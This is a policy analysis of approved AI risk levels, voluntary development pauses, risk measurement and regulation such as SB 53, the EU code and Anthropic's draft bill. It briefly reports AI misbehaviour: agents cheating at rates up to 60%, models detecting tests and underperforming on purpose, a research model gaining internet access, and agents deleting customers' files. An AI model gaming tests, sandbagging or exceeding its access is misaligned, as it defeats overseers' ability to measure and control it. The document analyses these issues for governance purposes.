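Two companies slowed their own work in the second half of 2026, when no law set an acceptable level of risk. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) covers the first slowdown, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) covers the second. OpenAI describes the third in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Date | Company | What it did | Its reason |
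|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused some work on Astra | Couldn't rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training and moved resources to safety | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
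| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might cross the company's own threshold. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and had released Astra by 11 September. This looks a little like reducing risk only as far as the limit requires, except that OpenAI had written the limit itself.

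Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that a developer will sometimes reduce risk further without being forced to. Amodei says that no incident prompted it and that the company had decided its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will set dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

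Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland's group, so the estimates aren't independent. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

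Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. The comparison may be fair about the speed of the race, but it leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the model weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. Nobody has published an estimate of how much either company's pauses reduced the probability of a catastrophe.

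The pauses may also have been a smaller sacrifice than they appear. Another commenter on the Anthropic delay asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position can use the chips freed by a training pause to serve existing customers.

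### How much of the known good practice developers adopt

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored each company's framework against practices from established safety-critical industries. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the top-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

Each practice behind that 54% was already in at least one developer's framework, so the typical company had left out much that a competitor had put in writing. Amodei expects good practices to spread from company to company, but by the end of 2025 most of them hadn't spread far. No developer had fully committed to the practices behind the other 46 points. On these, even the industry's leaders were well behind what nuclear plants and airlines have to do.

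The scores measure documents, though, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A lawyer might advise it to promise little, because breaking a published commitment is embarrassing and sometimes illegal. The assessment also came out before the incidents and pauses of 2026, so some developers may have improved their policies since then.

### What approval might change

When no risk level had been approved, some frontier developers still took costly precautions that no law required. But most of these precautions were brief, they differed greatly between companies, and several followed an embarrassing incident. If a government declined to approve a level because it trusted developers to find a safer one themselves, it would be relying on companies whose agents' cheating rates range from 1% to 60%.

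This record can't show what the same companies would do after a government approved a level, because their reasons for restraint may change. Developers would still want agents that don't delete customers' files. But a company that had been cautious because it didn't know how much risk the public would tolerate would now have an official answer.

Developers may be showing some restraint because there is no law yet. Amodei presents Anthropic's delay and waiting period as showing that it believes in the law it is proposing, and OpenAI's leaders discussed a joint pause while calls for legislation were growing. Companies that want to influence a law, or to show that they don't need one, have a reason to behave well while politicians are deciding. Once the law passes, that reason disappears, and their voluntary precautions might shrink even if their liability stayed the same. The effect on total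 risk would depend on whether the law required more than the precautions it replaced.

The best evidence would come from one country approving a level before others did, especially one that covered only some risks. If a company relaxed its biological safeguards after the government approved a level for biological risk, but kept improving its cybersecurity, approval would be the likely cause. Comparing countries would be harder if the company sold the same model everywhere, because its behaviour would then change in every country at once.

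## Can anyone tell whether an AI developer is below an approved level?

An approved level of 0.1% a year can affect a developer only if someone can tell whether the developer's risk of causing an AI catastrophe is above or below that level. Nobody can yet do this reliably. A developer that faces an outside assessor and can't predict the result has a reason to stay well below the approved level, but one that chooses the method itself may be able to meet the level on paper without becoming any safer.

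### How people estimate the risk

A risk model breaks a possible disaster into steps and assigns a number to each. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who use AI to collect email addresses and write malware and convincing messages, to hold small businesses to ransom. AI makes each step quicker and easier, which can increase the number of attacks and the share that succeed. One recent method starts with how the attack would go without AI, uses test scores to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combines the steps into a single figure. Researchers have used it to build nine models of cyber risk.

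Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar exercise. The company studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every phase had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI could take over.

Some of the figures in a risk model come from capability tests, which can miss things an AI model can do. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds once in every 200 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 200 times in a row, in which case the testers would conclude that it couldn't do the task. A criminal who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

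Small differences in how testers word the task can also change scores, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and testers may give a model weaker tools than its later users will have. A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

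Even a perfect test wouldn't show how many people want to carry out an attack or how much damage they would do. Analysts estimate both from history and expert judgement. Google calls its estimates of harm from these weapons "highly uncertain" because data is scarce. It doesn't try to calculate the danger from AI that automates AI research, since nothing like that has happened before. Ziosi and colleagues say the lack of precedent also makes it hard to estimate the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

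Errors in the separate steps of a risk estimate build up. Suppose an analyst expects ten groups a year to try to use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The analyst gives each group a 10% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, then a 1% chance of breaking into its target, then a 10% chance of turning the break-in into a catastrophe. Multiplying the four figures gives a yearly risk of about 0.1%. If each figure has a typical error of a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result has a typical error of a factor of nine. The 95% range runs from about 0.001% to 7%. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% couldn't tell from this estimate whether the developer's risk was far below the limit or seventy times above it.

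### When an outsider does the measuring

Paper mills and sewage works kept a safety margin because they couldn't fully control their monthly results. A developer facing an outside assessor would have the same motive, and the errors here are much larger. With a typical error of a factor of nine, a developer that wanted a 95% chance of passing would have to reduce its true risk to about 0.003%. The best level for society in the earlier worked example was 0.014%, so uncertainty would make this developer more careful than it ought to be. The extra caution wouldn't cost much. Safety spending plus expected harm would total about $0.9 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion at the best level for society and $1.3 billion if the developer stopped at the limit.

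The developer keeps this margin only if it can't predict the error. If the official method always gave a third of the true risk, developers would aim for a passing result and end up with three times the permitted risk, perhaps without knowing it. Many errors in AI risk estimates are probably consistent in this way, because assessors tend to rely on similar tests and similar guesses about attackers.

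Some developers treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, even when they measure the risk themselves. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities. Google has a category for models when it can't rule out that they have reached one of its critical capability levels, and it promises to add safeguards accordingly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out when they apply their thresholds.

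Outsiders also measure risk less often than it may seem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models since November 2023, but the tests behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measure what models can do, not the probability of a catastrophe. In many assessments that companies describe as external, the developer chooses and pays the assessors, decides what they examine, and may be able to stop them from publishing bad results. Ziosi and colleagues add that assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss some risks, while developers worry that deeper access could expose their secrets.

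### When the developer chooses the method

A developer can get a low risk estimate without falsifying anything. Suppose it has four respectable methods, each right on average but with a typical error of a factor of three. If the errors are independent and the developer uses the lowest result, that result will typically be about a third of the true figure.

This would be enough to make the 0.1% limit useless in the worked example. With no limit, fear of lawsuits would lead the developer to reduce its risk to 0.29%. The table shows what happens if the regulator accepts the developer's estimate.

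| What the method finds | True risk that a 0.1% limit allows | Developer's risk if liability remains | Developer's risk if compliance removes liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figure | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A third of it | 0.3% | 0.29% | 0.3% |
| A tenth of it | 1% | 0.29% | 1% |

In the bottom-right case, the developer spends nothing on safety, and its risk is more than three times what it would be with no limit. A limit that looks strict can therefore increase risk if the measurement is lax enough and compliance protects the developer in court. A judge might deny that protection to a company that knowingly understated its risk, but would find it harder to penalise one for choosing the most favourable of several accepted methods.

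Specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in autumn 2024 tended to agree that companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds, with a score of 1.44 on a scale from −2 to +2. They also tended to agree that reliable ways to estimate the risks are lacking (1.23). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Private-sector respondents worried less than the others about the limitations of model tests (0.67 compared with 1.46). These are opinions about what companies might do, so they can't show that any company has understated its risk.

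### How Google changed its tests

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro contains the best-documented example of a developer changing its method. Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, and a model that reaches one might reach a critical level before the next assessment.

Google's older cyber test has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each covers a single task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the hard ones, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 and passed the alert threshold. Google had also prepared 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish any, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

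| Cyber test | Gemini 2.5 models | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges in the old test | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| New challenges simulating whole attacks | No result given | 0 of 13 |

Google had good reasons to change the test. It expected the old challenges to become too easy to measure further progress, and the score of 11 out of 12 suggests it was right. The new challenges are also more realistic, because real attackers have to complete a whole attack. Google reported the old score and kept the alert. It even counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved through unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

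Even so, Google set the critical level, commissioned the harder test and decided what the results meant. A score of zero can also hide progress, because a model that completes four of five stages scores the same as one that completes none. Google called the results preliminary and said it hoped to give more details later. Outsiders had little basis for judging how close the model was to the critical level.

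Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks changed more. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold. Google at first couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but after further analysis concluded that it hadn't. The newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold.

The newer model doesn't seem to have been less capable. It did better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA and showed no significant change on one about solving problems in virology laboratories. But Google had revised its framework between the two assessments. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that most needed strict safeguards. The assessment of Gemini 3 Pro put more weight on the harm a model would add in the real world and less on capability alone.

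So the alert probably went away because Google changed how it measured the risk. The new measure may well be better, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be little help to a terrorist. Google also kept its safeguards in place, so there is no sign that it used the new result to do less. The example shows how much freedom a developer has, though not that Google abused it. If a government had approved a level of risk and let the developer decide how to measure it, a similar change could have turned a failure into a pass.

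Other developers have to make similar judgements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how each member of this industry body decides what evidence shows that a model has crossed a cyber threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. It acknowledges that these decisions can be difficult.

A regulator could take away this freedom by prescribing one test for everyone, but the test would soon be out of date. One generation of models solved half of Google's hard challenges, and the next solved almost all of them. The UK AI Security Institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Developers might also improve only what the test covered, as some carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side. A safer approach would be to let the test change but run the old and new versions on the same models,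 so that outsiders could see how much of any change in the verdict came from the new test.

### Staying just under a compute threshold

Regulators can measure training compute far more accurately than risk, so a developer that wants to get below a compute threshold has to train the model differently rather than just choose a favourable estimate. For example, it could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid the extra duties that apply above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

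Some respondents to the public consultation that accompanied Schuett and colleagues' survey thought compute thresholds would be easy to game. They pointed out that developers can produce a capable model with less computation by using more efficient methods or by removing duplicates and poor material from the training data. A developer could therefore stay under the threshold while its models became more dangerous.

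These respondents described what companies could do, which isn't evidence that any company has done it. A cluster of models just below the threshold, with few just above it, would be better evidence. Companies slightly behind the leaders are probably the most tempted to stay below the threshold, because a frontier developer would have to give up too much capability to do so. Even a clear cluster wouldn't prove that the threshold had increased risk, because some of those companies might otherwise have trained larger and more dangerous models.

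### What Norway's offshore regulator learned

Norway's offshore regulator has considered when a numerical limit makes sense. In a presentation based on work by the regulator's consultants, Ersdal sorts activities by how well people understand their risks. The main test is whether different teams of analysts would reach the same answer.

| Knowledge | How to recognise it | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
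| Strong | Teams get the same result even if they choose their own methods and data | Established good practice or numerical limits |
| Medium | Teams get the same result only if someone prescribes the methods and data | Criteria that rely on judgement, possibly with numbers as well |
| Weak | Analysis gives some insight into the risks and helps people compare options | Caution, with designs that can withstand surprises |

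A familiar type of platform in a well-known area belongs in the top row. Prototypes with little data and unproven methods belong in the bottom row, and frontier AI fits that description. Knowledge about losing control of an AI system is clearly weak. For some cyberattacks it may be closer to medium, because analysts have past attacks to study and might roughly agree if a regulator told them which model and data to use. But if the prescribed method were flawed, they could all agree on the same wrong answer.

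Google's assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks wouldn't qualify as strong either, because changing the method apparently changed the result.

On this scale, a government shouldn't rely on an approved probability of AI catastrophe for now. It should put more weight on precautions that work even if the estimate is wrong. Norway's lifeboat rules work this way. The nearest equivalent in AI might be keeping a powerful new model off the internet during tests, even if nobody expects it to break into anything.

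Ersdal also gives provisional scores to different ways of regulating. Prescribed limits get their lowest score for encouraging further risk reduction where knowledge is weak, which supports the worry that developers would stop at the limit. However, the scores reflect the judgement of the regulator and its consultants, not a comparison of actual accidents. Ersdal also notes that where knowledge is very strong, a regulator can require solutions it knows will work. That leaves fairly few situations where a numerical limit is clearly the best tool.

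### Is it still worth asking for a number?

Even so, developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and a required estimate would at least make that risk public. The EU's code of practice lets a developer describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", which is hard to prove wrong. If the developer instead published the four figures behind its estimate of 0.1%, a critic could challenge each one. An expert who thought the attackers' chance of breaking into their target was 5% rather than 1% could show that the total should be 0.5%.

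People can also check some of those figures long before a catastrophe. Independent testers can measure how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, and police may learn how many groups are trying. If the developer had assumed that 10% of attempts would succeed and testers found that 40% did, the risk estimate would have to quadruple. These checks would be less useful for the last step because catastrophic attacks are rare.

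Officials may mistake a rough estimate for a precise one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A company that reports a risk of 0.09% against a limit of 0.1% appears to comply, but the comparison would be almost meaningless if the estimate could be off by a factor of nine.

A government could ask for a risk estimate without basing approval on it alone. Schuett and colleagues' respondents seemed to favour this. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (a score of 1.22), and agreed more strongly that a company should examine a model further if it exceeded one (1.49). But they were split or undecided about a strict rule against releasing such a model (0.00). Developers would have less reason to manipulate the estimate under this arrangement, because a low one wouldn't guarantee approval.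 However, since exceeding the threshold wouldn't necessarily stop a release, a careful developer would also have less reason to keep a margin below it.

Someone other than the developer could make part of the estimate. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have less reason than developers to understate the cost of a disaster. Estimating the loss is easier than estimating its probability, since analysts can work out what a long power cut would cost without knowing how likely an AI system is to cause one.

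An estimate of the loss would help a government choose how strict to be. But it wouldn't show whether a particular developer had reached the approved level, because someone would still have to estimate the probability.

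## Which rules keep risk falling below an approved level, and do AI proposals contain them?

A government can require a developer to keep reducing risk even if nobody can say exactly how large the risk is. Regulators in other fields have required firms to make every reasonable improvement or to match the best firms, tightened limits on set dates, charged firms for each unit of harm, and kept firms liable even after they complied. Each approach depends on something that AI may lack, such as a reliable measurement or someone who wants to look for improvements. The AI rules and proposals of December 2026 contain only parts of these approaches.

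### Radiation doses under a continuing duty

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, limits a worker's radiation dose to 5 rem a year, about eight times what the average American receives. Even below that limit, plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP.

The combined dose of workers at a typical reactor fell from about 800 person-rem in 1980 to under 100 by the late 2010s. Over the same period, the average for workers with a measurable dose fell from about 0.7 rem to about 0.1 rem, which is 2% of the limit.

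The duty to reduce doses doesn't explain all of the fall in them. Until the NRC's revised rules took full effect in 1994, its regulations said only that plants "should" make every reasonable effort, and about three-quarters of the fall came before then. The same revision tightened the limit, which had allowed some workers up to 12 rem in a single year. The industry's own inspectors at INPO also compared plants' doses and set targets. Some of the fall came from changes that also benefited plants financially. They shortened refuelling shutdowns, when workers receive most of their dose, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off.

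ALARA is easier to apply to radiation than to most risks. Workers wear dosimeters, so a manager can see which jobs cause the highest doses. The NRC also assigns a dollar value to avoided dose when it judges whether an improvement is worthwhile. That value was $2,000 per person-rem from 1995, and the NRC raised it to $5,200 in 2022. If a $400,000 shield would spare workers 100 person-rem, its benefit was worth $200,000 at the old value, which is less than the shield costs, but is worth $520,000 at the new one. Raising the dollar value can therefore make the duty stricter without changing the dose limit.

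Critics think the duty makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. The usual argument for it is that any additional radiation, however little, adds to the risk of cancer. If very low doses are harmless, a plant that spends money to get from 0.1 rem to 0.05 doesn't make anyone safer. In May 2025 a presidential executive order told the NRC to reconsider both the assumption and the duty, and to consider fixed limits instead. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered the Department of Energy to drop ALARA from its own rules, which cover the national laboratories and former weapons sites.

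These moves could be an unusually direct test of the objection. If doses rise at sites that lose the duty but not at similar sites that keep it, the duty was holding risk down and the limit alone was not enough. If doses stay flat everywhere, cost and peer pressure were probably enough to keep them down. Researchers would need several years of data and would have to allow for changes in the kind of work at each site.

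### Why the same duty disappointed in Norway

Norwegian oil companies also have to keep reducing risk below their limits, but both the regulator's consultants and their critic Vinnem think this requirement has worked poorly. Ersdal explains that ALARP depends on something driving the search for good measures. An inspector can ask a company why it rejected a measure, but can't easily ask about one that nobody thought of.

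Companies often defend their choices with cost-benefit calculations, which tend to favour doing nothing about rare disasters. If an accident would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and few safety measures on an oil platform are that cheap. Ersdal thinks this reasoning shifts attention from protection towards development and growth.

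Ersdal proposes regulating how companies search for improvements and giving them new incentives to improve. He doesn't expect a large effect, since he also thinks companies would probably behave much as before under any of the regimes Norway has considered.

Still, ALARP can work with very rough estimates, which is a large advantage for AI. Suppose a developer puts its yearly risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.1%, and a new safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve it. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. If the true risk were nine times lower than the estimate, it would still prevent about $56 million, nearly three times its cost. A regulator could insist on it without knowing whether the developer was above or below an approved level. Expensive measures with modest benefits would be much harder to judge.

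In the earlier worked example, a 0.1% limit on its own left the developer's risk at 0.1%. If inspectors could also require every safeguard that cost up to three times its benefit, the risk would fall to about 0.005%, and society's total cost would fall from $1.3 billion to $0.8 billion a year. That result assumes the inspectors know about every safeguard. A regulator could get closer to it by making developers publish the safeguards they considered and their reasons for rejecting them, so that rivals, researchers and former employees could point out what was missing.

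### Limits that tighten on a schedule

If a limit falls on dates fixed in advance, firms have no reason to hide how far they can reduce risk, because their own good results don't trigger the next cut. The burden of justifying new exposure limits stopped OSHA from replacing its old ones. Putting the schedule in the original rule shifts that burden to whoever wants to stop the cuts.

The regulator doesn't need to know exactly where the schedule should end. In the worked example, a limit that started at 0.1% and halved every two years would reach the best level for society, 0.014%, in about six years. The limit would have to halve ten times in all, to about 1 in a million, before the total cost to society rose back to what it was at 0.1%. But this assumes that every halving costs the same $100 million. If some of the risk can't be removed, a schedule that went on too long would amount to a ban.

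European car standards show that a limit can fall without actual emissions falling to match. The limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars fell from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.08 in 2014, a cut of 84%. But carmakers had to meet it only in a laboratory test. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compiled road measurements from 15 modern diesels and found that they emitted about seven times the limit on average. The following year Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million cars with software that could detect the test. Emissions on the road fell much further after the EU added road tests in 2017.

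A schedule for AI would face a worse version of the same problem, because AI models can also detect tests and nobody can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe in actual use. It might work better for things testers can measure repeatedly, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards.

### Matching the best firms

For toxic air pollutants, the US Clean Air Act bases its minimum standards on what the cleanest plants already achieve. An existing plant must generally do at least as well as the average of the best 12% in its category, and a new plant must match the best similar one. The EPA can set these minimums without estimating how many people the pollutant harms.

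The standard should rise as the leaders improve, but this isn't automatic. The EPA has to review each standard every eight years, but a federal appeals court has ruled that it needn't recalculate the leaders' average when it does. The formula would also work poorly for frontier AI because there are so few developers. In categories with fewer than 30 plants, the law averages the best five, which would include almost everyone in a field of six AI companies. A rule for AI would probably have to use the single best developer for each safeguard.

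*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a voluntary minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developer already uses. FAR.AI also tested how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. A duty to match the leaders would have required two of the four developers to improve their safeguards, however likely anyone thought a catastrophe was.

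Such a duty pushes weaker developers to improve more than it pushes the leaders. The best developer would have no obligation to improve, and the ratchet effect might even lead it to hold back. Matching the best developer also won't be enough if the whole industry falls short, as the assessment of developers' safety frameworks suggested it does.

### Charges and lasting liability

A firm that pays for every unit of harm still has a reason to improve after it meets a limit. In 1992 Sweden began charging large combustion plants for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted. It returned almost all of the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produced, so plants cleaner than average got back more than they paid. The share of plants with equipment to cut these emissions rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% in 1993. By 2007 emissions per unit of energy had roughly halved.

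Sweden could do this because meters measured the plants' emissions continuously. A charge on the risk of an AI catastrophe would have to rely on estimates. A developer with a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage should pay $1 billion a year, but an estimate wrong by a factor of nine could produce a bill of about $110 million or $9 billion. Developers would then have more to gain from a favourable estimate than from most safety measures. Charging for incidents would be more practical, although developers might report fewer of them.

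Liability makes developers pay after harm occurs, so nobody has to estimate its probability in advance. It gives them a reason to reduce risk below an approved level only if compliance isn't a complete defence. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. A court can take into account that a maker met safety requirements, but compliance frees the maker from liability only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. The rules cover individuals who suffer injury or lose property or data, so they leave out much of the damage from a large cyberattack.

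American developers can also expect lawsuits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer that can't predict its liability may take extra care, but it will also value any law that protects it from claims.

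### A trigger is not an approved level

A law can set a numerical threshold for government action without declaring any risk acceptable. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. As Neely (2026) points out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, these thresholds don't make smaller harms acceptable. Similarly, a law that lets inspectors immediately close a restaurant that poses an imminent danger doesn't permit every lesser hygiene breach.

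The figures also leave out probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping somebody kill a million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, but a judge might not call the risk imminent, whereas a model about to help somebody kill 60 people would clearly qualify.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, all current US bills define catastrophic risk with similar figures, 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses 50 deaths or $1 billion to describe the severe harms the company looks for. A statutory definition can therefore shape a company's own safety work. If developers organised that work around disasters of this size, they might neglect an accident that would kill 40 people, even though no government had said such an accident was acceptable.

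### The EU's code of practice

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must define levels of risk for each danger, mainly by what the model can do, and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet these criteria. The EU's AI Office can question their choices, but it hasn't set an acceptable probability itself. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the binding EU AI Act.

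METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for developers, has the company decide whether a risk is unacceptable by considering its own test results, the ways an attack could happen, and the scale and probability of the harm. In the November 2025 version, which draws mainly on the EU code, METR says it doesn't believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Still, a company could presumably copy much of it and be well on the way to compliance.

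The code requires developers to keep up with the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research and practice, but this applies most clearly to their safety frameworks and tests. Safeguards have to be good enough to make the risk acceptable, as the developer has already defined it. So the code pushes developers to keep improving how they measure risk, without clearly obliging them to keep reducing it. Better tests may reveal dangers that old ones missed, but they can also let a developer work with a smaller safety margin.

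Another provision gives developers a modest reason not to let risk rise. A developer can skip some outside evaluations if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process. That saves time and money, which matters to a company that releases a model every few months.

The AI Act also contains a weak form of compliance defence. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must take the provider's commitments under the code of practice into account when setting the amount. This rule doesn't protect the provider from claims by people it has injured.

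### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under it, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report critical safety incidents. The act defines catastrophic risk by the same figures as Anthropic's draft, but it sets no maximum probability for such a disaster. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

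In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They support the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. They also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it is told about serious incidents.

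SB 53 sets no approved risk level at which a developer could stop, but it doesn't require any particular reduction in risk either. A company can comply by following its own framework, even a modest one. Disclosure can still change behaviour. After American plants had to publish their emissions, exposure to chemicals inside them fell, though perhaps not because of the disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. That is a reason to expect SB 53 to prevent some backsliding, but not to expect steady improvement.

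### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would require much the same kind of openness below its trigger. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine developers' models and practices and would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

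The evaluators could push developers to do better, but the draft gives them little reason to be strict. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but the developer could still choose a lenient evaluator next time. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require evaluators to be licensed.

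Anthropic had proposed something stronger a few months earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, it called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and for fines based on a developer's global revenue that would increase with repeated violations. Such fines would give a developer a reason to keep a safety margin, and a bigger reason after each violation.

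The rules would be hard to tighten later. Hashim writes that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so stronger federal requirements would need a new act of Congress. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which wouldn't defer to it. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

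The draft could also leave risk higher than if no new law passed, because it would override some state laws, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. States couldn't suspend a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks a court order restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to get than it is today. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws but give the federal government more power in return. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

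In response to some of these criticisms, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the risk figures came directly from California law and that the bill wouldn't absolve companies of liability, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). He accepted that it might be time to reconsider the figures. Anthropic also told lawmakers that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

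If liability survives, the trigger gives a careful developer no obvious reason to become less careful. The draft could backfire mainly because its override could remove stricter state rules and prevent new ones. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, and these could outweigh the loss if the state laws it replaced were weak.

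### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with the power to stop models from hacking other systems, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

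The companies later agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December, each must hire an external auditor, form a team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

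Each company will write its own minimum, as Norwegian oil companies did, and will have a similar incentive to choose one it can easily meet. The auditors will also need good methods, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of an OpenAI policy blueprint from June, warns that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that don't yet exist. The accord could still do some good if the auditors compare companies and the boards see the results, which is roughly how INPO put pressure on nuclear plants.

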